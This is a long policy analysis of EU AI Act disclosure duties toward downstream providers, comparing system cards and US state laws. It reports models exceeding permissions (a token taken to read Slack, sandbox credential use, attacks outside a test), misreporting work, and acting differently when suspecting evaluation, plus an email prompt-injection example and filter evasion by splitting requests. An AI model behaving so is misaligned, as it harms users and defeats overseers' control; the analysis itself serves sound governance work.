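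Mondaq describes two sets of early requests from the AI Office, one on safety and security and one sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As described, neither set covered what developers tell downstream providers. A company that thinks its developer has told it too little can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2), and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists "information owed to downstream providers" among the subjects that the complaints channel covers. A complaint could lead to a Commission decision and, if the developer challenged it, to a ruling by the EU's courts, but that would probably take years.

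The Commission could act sooner by amending Annex XII, which Article 53(6) allows it to do in light of technological developments. The agent incidents of 2026 would be a reasonable ground for an amendment. A new item on known dangerous capabilities would make clear what developers have to write. Until then, the most cautious course for Bracken's developer is to include the two sentences.

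## What may a provider lawfully leave out?

A provider can usually leave out the technical details of a dangerous capability, such as the prompts that bring it out, but the AI Act gives little support for concealing that the capability exists. Bracken's developer could tell customers that the model can exploit software flaws and sometimes exceeds its permissions, and keep the test methods and training recipe to itself. Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects trade secrets and confidential business information but doesn't mention security, which is often the better reason for withholding something. Open-source models have a separate exemption.

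### Trade secrets

In the European Commission's text of Article 53, the documentation duty applies "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. In EU legislation, "without prejudice to" normally means that one rule leaves another in force, rather than "except for". The clause also refers to "Union and national law", so a developer can't create a trade secret just by marking a page "confidential".

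Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that "confidential business information" should have to meet the same conditions, because developers could otherwise apply the label to almost anything. Margoni and King note that national courts routinely reject vague claims, for example that "all company information" is secret.

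Bracken's training recipe probably meets all three conditions, and so does a private set of hacking exercises that took the developer a year to build. The fact that Bracken can exploit software flaws is a poor fit for them, because anyone with an account could discover it by trying. Keeping it secret might help the developer retain customers, but by hiding a drawback rather than by protecting know-how that a competitor could use. Bracken's tendency to exceed its permissions is a harder case. A customer might need to run thousands of tasks to notice it, so the developer could argue that the finding is both secret and expensive to produce.

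Even a genuine trade secret doesn't have absolute protection, since the directive allows disclosure that EU law requires. But Article 53, which requires disclosure, also preserves trade secrets, so the reasoning is circular. Margoni and King would resolve the circularity case by case, with secrecy as the exception, and they draw on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a credit-scoring company cited trade secrets when a person asked how it had processed their data. The Court held that the company must give the disputed information at least to an authority or court, which would weigh the interests. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) reads the judgment to mean that trade secrecy can't be a categorical ground for refusal. In *Antea Polska* (2022), a case on public contracts, the Court held that public buyers can't simply accept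 a bidder's claim that something is secret. Even if the claim is sound, buyers must disclose the essential content in a neutral form, such as a summary, as far as possible.

The sentence "Bracken can exploit known flaws in unpatched software" is much like such a summary, because it gives the essential content of secret tests without showing anyone how to repeat them. But neither judgment concerned one company asking another about a product. The first involved a person's rights under data protection law, and the second involved public authorities. Margoni and King apply their argument mainly to the public summary of training content. The judgments support disclosure to Bracken's customers but do not settle the matter.

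The larger problem is that the developer first decides what is secret, and a customer can't easily dispute a claim about information it hasn't seen. Gauci complains that merely asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct even regulators, and proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate such claims, after which regulators would automatically see the material in a secure setting. That would help the AI Office but not the maker of a coding agent. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi and colleagues accept that trade secret restrictions may be proportionate, but observe that in practice the restrictions further reduce the technical information available to downstream providers.

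### Confidentiality after disclosure

Article 53(7) requires recipients to treat anything they obtain under Article 53, "including trade secrets", according to the confidentiality duties in Article 78. This wording implies that developers will share some trade secrets, although Margoni and King describe the paragraph as a limit on what developers share.

Article 78 is mainly about authorities, and it is less clear whether it binds a software company. *Recital 167* refers to "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation". The introductory note to the Code's Transparency chapter, as published by the European Commission, applies the confidentiality duty to anyone who receives information on the Model Documentation Form and expects them to protect that information with adequate cybersecurity. If these duties cover downstream providers, Bracken's developer has less reason to fear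 sharing secrets with them. Otherwise, it can ask them for a confidentiality agreement.

### How a published finding can help an attacker

If a developer announced that its model was the best at breaking into hospital networks, a criminal would spend less time choosing a model. If the developer added that its filter misses requests split into harmless-looking pieces, the criminal would also know how to get past the filter. A description of the software and extra training that doubled the model's success rate might let a skilled attacker rebuild the testers' set-up. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises a concern about this last kind of information, saying that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing them, could be sensitive to share.

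Restricting the information to downstream providers gives only limited protection. If Bracken has 50,000 business customers and anyone with a credit card can become one, an attacker can sign up and read the same information.

The risk depends on how much detail the developer gives. The figures in the table are invented.

| Level of detail | What Bracken's developer might disclose | Value to the coding agent's maker | Value to an attacker |
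|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Bracken can exploit known flaws in unpatched software when it has a command line | High, because the maker can restrict network access and credentials | Low, because the attacker can find out by trying |
| Severity | It broke into 30 of 40 practice machines, at a cost of about €5 each | High, because it shows how strict the restrictions should be | Some, because it helps in choosing a model |
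| Measurement | The machines ran outdated software, and Bracken had ten attempts at each with its safeguards off | High, because the maker can compare the test with its own product | Usually low, unless the test tasks are themselves sensitive |
| Elicitation | The exact prompts, tools and extra training that produced the best score | Low, unless the maker is building its own safeguards | High |

Information about measurement overlaps with information about elicitation, because readers can't judge a poor score without knowing how the testers tried to bring out the capability. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to describe their elicitation techniques and the safeguards active during testing. If some details are too hazardous to publish, they recommend that developers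 give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print its statement in the report.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, suggests another compromise in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers could publish how many hours they spent enhancing a model, or general principles such as the use of tools, without the specifics. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about how much more to reveal.

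Developers already leave out much of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that examples of test material and detailed elicitation conditions were among the less well-developed items in every report it examined. Both can be sensitive, but readers can't tell whether a developer omitted them to protect the public or to save effort.

### Withholding against warning

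The case for withholding is strongest when attackers would learn something they couldn't easily discover themselves and customers could do little with the information. A new route to a biological weapon is the obvious example, because a single malicious reader could do enormous harm with it, while the maker of a coding agent can't do much beyond blocking questions on biology. The Frontier Model Forum generally favours publishing high-level findings, but it considers confirmation of a specific new biological threat potentially too sensitive to publish. It would also withhold exploitable weaknesses until the developer has fixed them.

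The Forum accepts that if a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. A customer comparing two models might therefore find ten pages about the harmless one and a single line about the dangerous one. The guidelines also reflect the views of the companies that would withhold the information, which have other reasons to do so. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without liability protections, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Article 53 doesn't recognise fear of a lawsuit as a ground for withholding information.

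The case for warning is much stronger for Bracken's hacking ability. An attacker can discover it in an afternoon by trying the model on a practice machine, and the companies building on Bracken can use a warning to restrict their products. Those companies also need to know how severe the problem is, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts requires different precautions from one that usually succeeds.

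The law probably supports a similar division. A developer that withholds its elicitation methods can argue that customers don't need them for a "good understanding" of the model, or that they are trade secrets. The provider of a systemic-risk model can add that Article 55 requires it to reduce systemic risks, and that publishing instructions for attacks would increase them. These are much weaker reasons to conceal that the capability exists.

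A developer can also warn customers about a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Suppose it discovers that a certain phrase hidden in an email makes Bracken reveal passwords, and a fix will take two months. It could tell customers not to let Bracken read outside email while Bracken has access to passwords. An attacker who saw the warning would learn that there was a weakness, but would still have to find the phrase.

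### Telling selected customers in confidence

A model provider could share details confidentially when they are too sensitive to publish. The workshop participants supported sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. The Frontier Model Forum would let trusted networks, including researchers, government agencies and key vendors, see detailed methods and analysis. It would at first share specific vulnerabilities only with organisations that need them for a decision, which may include a deployer, and then more widely after a fix or a set period such as 12 months. On that reasoning, the coding agent's maker should qualify for at least some of the information, although the Forum doesn't mention such companies.

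Leading developers already share some findings among themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers capabilities of concern, including offensive cyberattacks, and lets recipients use the information only for safety and security. The information-sharing pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not their customers. Outside reviewers also sometimes see more than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on a version containing five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one.

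Extending this to customers would raise fairness problems, because a developer would naturally invite a large bank before a three-person start-up, even if the start-up's product gave the model far more freedom. But Article 53(1)(b) covers every company that intends to build the model into an AI system, and under the Form's opening note, developers are expected to provide the downstream items "proactively". Confidential briefings can therefore add to the standard documentation but not replace it.

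A confidentiality agreement could also prevent the coding agent's maker from warning its own customers that the agent may exceed its instructions. A sensible agreement would keep the prompts and vulnerabilities secret but let the maker pass on the warning.

### What signatories can remove from published summaries

Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets signatories remove material from a published summary to keep safeguards effective or protect sensitive commercial information, but they must keep the high-level results. Bracken's developer could therefore leave out the trick of splitting requests into pieces, but would have to include its overall conclusion about cyberattacks.

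However, the term "high-level" gives the developer considerable discretion. The developer might write that it assessed the risk of cyber offence and found it acceptable with safeguards in place, which describes a result but doesn't tell a customer whether Bracken can exploit software flaws. The chapter's glossary doesn't define "sensitive commercial information" either, so a developer could try to apply the term to more than trade secrets.

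The measure doesn't require signatories to show where they have removed something. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes the entry "Appendix redacted", so readers know that something is missing. A gap in a summary is harder to notice because readers don't expect a summary to be complete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, asks developers to explain how they balanced transparency against security, privacy and misuse when choosing what to disclose. Even a one-sentence explanation would help a customer decide whether to ask for more.

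The least informative option is to announce only that a review took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers this option for outside reviews and acknowledges that it gives readers no information about the findings. The Code's summaries are more informative. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls them a significant improvement on earlier practice, though its ideal is full transparency with only the dangerous information redacted.

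Measure 10.2 governs what a developer publishes, not what it tells its customers under Article 53(1)(b). A developer that removes a finding from the public summary needs a separate justification for leaving it out of the downstream documentation.

### The open-source exemption

Suppose Sorrel's developer lets anyone download the model under a free and open-source licence. If it also publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and usage, Article 53(2) exempts it from preparing the file for authorities and the documentation for downstream providers. The company behind the dental booking assistant then has no right to the Annex XII information, and the Code's transparency measures don't apply. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

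The European Commission's guidelines explain the exemption partly by citing a recital that treats such models as highly transparent. This overstates their transparency, because nobody can tell from reading billions of parameters whether Sorrel writes working attack code. The company has to run the model and test it. In one respect it can do this better than the customer of a closed model, since it can train away Sorrel's refusals and see what the model does without them. Other people can do the same and publish their results. But a maker of dental software is unlikely to hire hackers to test the model, and the developer already knows the answer and could state it in a sentence.

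The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer, and the developer can check users' identities if the checks don't discriminate unfairly. The developer can also sell optional support or a premium version, but it loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, or if they can use the model only through the developer's own website and that site charges or carries advertising. The developer generally also loses the exemption if it requires personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data strictly for security and without commercial gain.

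The guidelines are less consistent about whether a licence may restrict use. One paragraph allows no restrictions beyond requiring attribution and sharing on comparable terms, but a later one permits proportionate, objective restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Sorrel's licence could probably forbid cyberattacks on that basis, but a ban on developing competing models would be much harder to justify.

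A developer that leaves capabilities and limitations out of its published usage information risks losing the exemption and having to provide all the documentation the exemption waives. But under the guidelines, that information is meant to help people use the model "for practical applications", so the developer could argue that it only has to cover ordinary abilities.

Bracken is a systemic-risk model, so it couldn't qualify even under the same licence as Sorrel. Excluding such models makes sense because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

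### The objection that longer documents warn nobody

More disclosure can leave customers less well informed. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report runs to more than 100 pages, and an engineer close to a product launch probably won't read a document that long and may miss a crucial warning. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that sharing too much information among organisations produces "low-value noise", which arrives without context, priorities or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions.

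This is a good reason not to list every harmful thing a model can do, but a poor reason to omit the most serious. The Forum warns in the same passage about sharing too little with those who most need the information. Bracken's developer can put its two sentences on the first page and the test conditions in an annex. A standard format would also help readers find the information. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for developers, but it covers only chemical and biological tests, and an ordinary software company would need something simpler.

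Box-ticking is harder to prevent. If the law required a line about dangerous capabilities, a cautious lawyer might write, "Like all advanced models, Bracken may produce harmful output." Developers would soon print the same line for every model, and customers would learn to skip it. The law could instead require information that would be false of a weaker model, such as Bracken's result in a named test. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, which is difficult to answer with a stock phrase. Their standard assesses only the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could still choose an easy test.

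In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice required a credit-scoring company's explanations to be concise and intelligible. Margoni and King argue that the intelligibility requirement should extend to documentation for AI models. If they are right, a developer that put its only warning on page 74 would struggle to show that it had given its customers a good understanding of the model.

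## What do developers tell downstream providers in practice?

Leading developers publish much more about dangerous capabilities than Annex XII requires, though they write mainly for the public and about their newest models. A company building a coding agent on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read in a public system card that the model can attack well-protected software, and that in tests it sometimes used credentials nobody had given it. A company that uses another developer's model may have to find out this kind of information for itself.

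### From model cards to system cards

In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed that every trained model should come with a short standard document called a model card. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, divided the card into nine sections, including training data, test results and ethical considerations. Under "Intended use", the developer would list the model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues compared the list of out-of-scope uses to the warnings on toys, and wanted developers to think about what people might mistakenly try. Their sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs recommends using it for jobs such as finding photos of smiling people, but not for judging emotions, because people can smile without being happy.

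The out-of-scope field came closer to covering foreseeable misuse than the "Intended uses" entry on the Model Documentation Form does. But it suited a model built for one task, because a developer could list its likely misuses in a few lines, which no one can do for a general-purpose model.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" that covered the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself, and reported what outside experts found when they tested whether it could help with weapons and hacking. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a blog post about one of Anthropic's cards, describes how model documentation changed from a "nutrition facts" label into a document mostly about safety testing, and attributes the change to competitive pressure. Competition explains why developers stopped describing their models' architecture, but it is a poor explanation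 for why they began publishing evidence that their own products can be dangerous.

A more likely reason is that companies made promises that depend on such tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Such frameworks typically describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then add. To keep these promises, a company needs to test its models before release, and a system card is the natural place to report the results.

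### Three developers, the same questions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one of the most detailed model cards. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 is much older, but it covers a model whose parameters anyone can download.

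| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous capabilities did the developer test? | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| What results does it give? | Scores, thresholds and comparisons with earlier models | Scores, expert ratings and comparisons with earlier models | Conclusions without scores |
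| Which unintended behaviours does it report? | Taking credentials, bypassing access controls, misreporting its own work | Using files or credentials from outside a sandbox | Inaccurate or objectionable output |
| What does it advise downstream providers to do? | Identify end users to OpenAI and set up alerts | Decide what happens when safeguards block a request | Add safeguards and test their own applications |
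| What does it withhold or leave unclear? | Names of attacked products, attack methods, weapons scenarios | Which results would have crossed a danger threshold | Test tasks and scores |

OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. In one test, its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack based on previously unknown flaws. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. From these results, the maker of a coding agent can see very clearly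 what the model can do.

The biology results are easier to misread. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper limit, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI explains the adjustment, but an engineer who skimmed the page and saw only the first number would be falsely reassured.

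The card also covers propensities. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. An AI monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 34 cases, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. At the same rate, a coding agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day would be flagged about six times a day. OpenAI cautions that the exercise is a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk among its customers, whose tasks are different.

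Anthropic tested for a similar tendency by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 39% for Mythos 5, which was released in June. Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit this behavior, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

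Low rates of misbehaviour are less reassuring because both models often suspect they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception at the highest effort setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in about half its samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that its models' suspicions make their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

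The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a different complaint about Anthropic's card, that it doesn't make clear what result would have put Mythos 5.2 above the company's second danger threshold for biology. In one exercise, participants worked with the model for 16 hours on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold, as it did for cyberattacks. The blogger agrees with the decision on biology, but a customer who reads that a model is below a threshold can't tell whether it is far below or just below.

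Meta's card for Llama 4 contains much less information. Meta concluded that the model doesn't introduce cyberattack risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but this doesn't rule out attacks that would ruin a small business. The card also warns that Llama 4 may produce inaccurate or objectionable responses, which is true of any language model. Developers can disclose more than this about an open model. Because anyone can remove such a model's safeguards, the right test is to retrain it as an attacker might. OpenAI did this when it released its downloadable gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and reported that even this version stayed below its "High" level.

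OpenAI tells readers that a danger exists without telling them how to reproduce it, and it is fairly open about what it leaves out. It withholds the names of the products Astra broke into, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems may still lack a fix. It describes its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report that contains details useful to attackers. It has shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outside experts.

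### Advice for companies that build on the models

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to downstream providers is about connecting a product to the developer's own safeguards. OpenAI suggests that companies with many end users attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive person without cutting off the whole product. Business customers can also arrange to be alerted when OpenAI's monitoring detects possible misbehaviour by the model.

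This monitoring depends on how a product connects to Astra. It doesn't cover requests sent through the Chat Completions interface. For requests sent through the Responses interface, it can normally pause or end a conversation automatically. To do that, OpenAI has to link the requests into one conversation, which it can't do if they neither carry the model's reasoning over from one request to the next nor use a connection that stays open (a WebSocket). Those requests can still trigger an alert. Two companies could therefore build nearly identical coding agents on Astra and get different protection because their engineers chose different settings.

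Anthropic gives its plainest warning in the FAQ on a product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The page states that the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough for someone to misuse them for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. An engineer comparing prices will probably see this long before opening a system card. The warning serves much the same purpose as the first of the two sentences that Bracken's developer could write, about exploiting software flaws. The page has no equivalent of the second, about what the model does without permission.

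The same page tells API customers to configure a fallback, which is another model that answers requests Fable's safeguards have flagged. Most Claude applications do this automatically, but companies that use the API have to set it up themselves. If the maker of a coding agent missed that instruction, the agent might stop halfway through a customer's legitimate security repair.

Some of the most useful advice is only implicit in the test results. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into someone else's open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. These results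 suggest that a coding agent's maker should state the agent's limits in its instructions and also block network access in case the instructions fail. Astra often identified the exercise as a possible simulation, so the rates might be different on a real network.

### The model alone and the finished product

A developer can test a model by itself or as part of a product that adds instructions and filters, and the results can differ greatly. OpenAI gave its models realistic office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It ran the tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

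| Share of tests with an unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all types | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all types | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. A company that writes its own instructions for an agent could leave it out without realising how much it matters, especially with Sol, which made unauthorised transactions about five times as often without the policy. The company might also never see these figures, because they are in the card for Astra, which a company that stays with Sol has little reason to read.

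When OpenAI tested whether Astra misleads users, it similarly left out the standard instructions discouraging deception that all its own products contain. The results may therefore describe an outside company's product better than they describe ChatGPT.

Safeguards can also work differently in different products. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when the earlier Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request in Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, but the API returned a refusal. Independent testers had to decide whether to measure Fable alone or the mixture of models that people use. Either choice is reasonable, but a downstream provider needs to know which one a score reflects.

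Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 lists cybersecurity scores from Mythos 5.2, a version that customers can't use without approval. In one test, Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws without help. The underlying model is the same, so the scores are a reasonable guide to what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, which a maker of coding agents should want to know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, likewise explains that they are two configurations of one model.

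### Late, corrected and missing cards

Companies often choose a model within days of its release, so a model card that appears a month later may be too late to affect a product's design. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI did better with Astra, publishing its card on the day of release.

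A card published on time can still change. OpenAI recorded six sets of changes to Astra's card in the month after its release, one of which corrected the scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections within two days, partly because several charts had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". This error matters because the two versions have different safeguards. Both companies list their corrections openly, but an engineer who saved a copy on launch day would still have the old version.

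Some information about a model never appears in its model card. According to thezvi's review, Anthropic acknowledged in an updated securities filing, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. The threshold matters little to somebody building a coding agent, but software engineers don't usually look for safety information in documents for investors.

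Developers are inconsistent in how they document their other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers that less capable model by itself, and reports a very low risk from misalignment, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as "High" for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical risk, so a customer can't assume that the cheapest is harmless. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) leaves out the more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.4.

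A less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved either. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Sonnet 5.5 used outside files or credentials in 5.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the more powerful Mythos 5.2. The maker of a coding agent might choose a smaller model because it is worse at breaking into computers, but get one that is slightly more likely to try. The maker can weigh the lower capability against the higher likelihood only if the developer has tested and documented both models.

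### What the larger studies measure

A few cards from large companies can't show what the rest of the industry does. The broader studies cover many more developers, but they measure what developers publish or promise rather than what they send to customers.

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for the AI Act's name, abbreviation and official number in more than 4.2 million Hugging Face cards, which describe models, datasets and small applications. Two people then read all 2,000 matches and discarded about 600, many of them because "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. That left 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total. Among model cards alone, about one in 2,000 mentioned the Act.

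Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 955 did so in a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared that they complied. Others told users in the EU that the Act applied to their use of the model, which reminds a downstream provider of its duties but gives it none of the facts it needs to carry them out. One owner claimed to be outside the rules because the model had used too little computation, mistaking the European Commission's rough test for a threshold in the Act itself.

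The study is still weak evidence about dangerous capabilities because it counts only cards that name the Act. It would leave out a card that described a model's hacking ability in detail without naming the Act, but include one that only claimed compliance. Many of the models probably either are too specialised for Article 53 to apply or qualify for the open-source exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers are relying on the exemption, and warn that uploading a model to Hugging Face isn't enough to qualify for it.

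The study also can't count documents that developers send only to their customers. The Act doesn't require developers to publish what they prepare under Annex XII, so a developer could comply fully without publishing any of it. An earlier study, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise, is more useful on what the cards contain. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems and found that technical details were usually present, while safety information was largely missing. That list is stricter than Annex XII, but the finding is consistent with what the annex requires and omits.

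Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young industry but not wholly unrealistic, since a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

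Most companies in the study scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. They test for familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so downstream providers may never learn from a system card about an unintended capability outside those categories. The study assessed only written commitments, though, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

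Two other surveys score public transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, rated 13 developers in December 2025 on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and customers. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. A developer could earn many of these points by describing its training data, without telling customers whether the model can write attack code.

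The AI Agent Index, published in early 2026, is more relevant because it covers finished agents. Only four of the 30 agents in the index had their own system card. A card for the underlying model isn't a substitute, because it doesn't cover the tools and permissions that the agent's maker has added. Agent makers may have reason to complain about how little model developers disclose to them, but most seem to disclose even less to their own customers.

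| Study | What it counts | Does it measure disclosure to downstream providers? |
|---|---|---|
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Public cards, discussions and software changes that name the AI Act | Only where the developer puts it on Hugging Face and mentions the Act |
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments in published safety frameworks | No, but it indicates which dangers developers will look for |
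| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Public information from developers | Only if it is public |
| AI Agent Index | Public information about finished agents | Not directly, since it mostly concerns the next step in the chain |

### Do public system cards already close the gap?

For a company building a coding agent on Astra, the system card, which any customer can read, largely makes up for the shortcomings of Annex XII. The card covers both the ability to attack software and the tendency to exceed permissions, gives rates for each, and explains most of the test conditions. But it contains very little of what Annex XII requires. OpenAI describes Astra's data and training in three short paragraphs and doesn't give the model's architecture or size. The card and the Form each supply most of what the other lacks, so an engineer who had both would know a good deal about the model.

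Article 53(1)(b) does not obviously prevent a developer from providing part of its documentation on a public website. If Bracken's developer published a card as full as Astra's and linked to it from the Form, it would have a strong argument that it had enabled a good understanding of the model. The argument would be weaker if the developer never told its customers that the card was relevant to them.

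The information can also be hard to find. Astra's card has more than 50 figures. Its overview rightly starts with the model's hacking ability, but then describes Astra's behaviour mainly by comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. A new customer learns that Astra is "better aligned" than a model they may never have used. The example of the stolen Slack token comes much later, in a section on simulations of OpenAI's internal work. An engineer who read only the overview could reasonably limit what customers ask the agent to do without limiting what the agent does by itself.

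Under EU rules, at least, publishing this much is also largely the developer's choice. The Code of Practice commits signatories to publish only a summary, and only when necessary, so OpenAI could publish a much shorter card for its next model without obviously breaking that commitment. Developers left architecture details out of these documents because of competitive pressure, which could eventually affect what they report about safety tests too, particularly if customers began to avoid models with the most alarming reported results.

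The argument fails completely when there is no system card. Sorrel is below the systemic-risk threshold, and its developer may never have published anything about its tests. The software company behind the dental assistant would have the Form, with its short list of intended uses, and perhaps a page of prices. If the company later gave the assistant access to patients' records, other developers' system cards, however good, would not help it find out what Sorrel might do with them.

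## How do American state laws treat the same question?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a summary of what they found about catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to inform downstream providers directly. Colorado will, also from 1 January 2027, require developers to warn businesses that use their systems about known harmful uses, but only where a system helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or something similarly important. The maker of a coding agent built on Bracken would learn most from the disclosures California requires. The company behind the dental assistant, which uses the smaller Sorrel, would probably learn nothing from the disclosures required by any of these laws.

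### California: which developers count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk class. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. The definition doesn't mention computation used for another model, so a capable distilled model could fall below this threshold too.

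A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A software company that fine-tunes Bracken on a few thousand of its own bug fixes probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because it hasn't itself used nearly enough computation.

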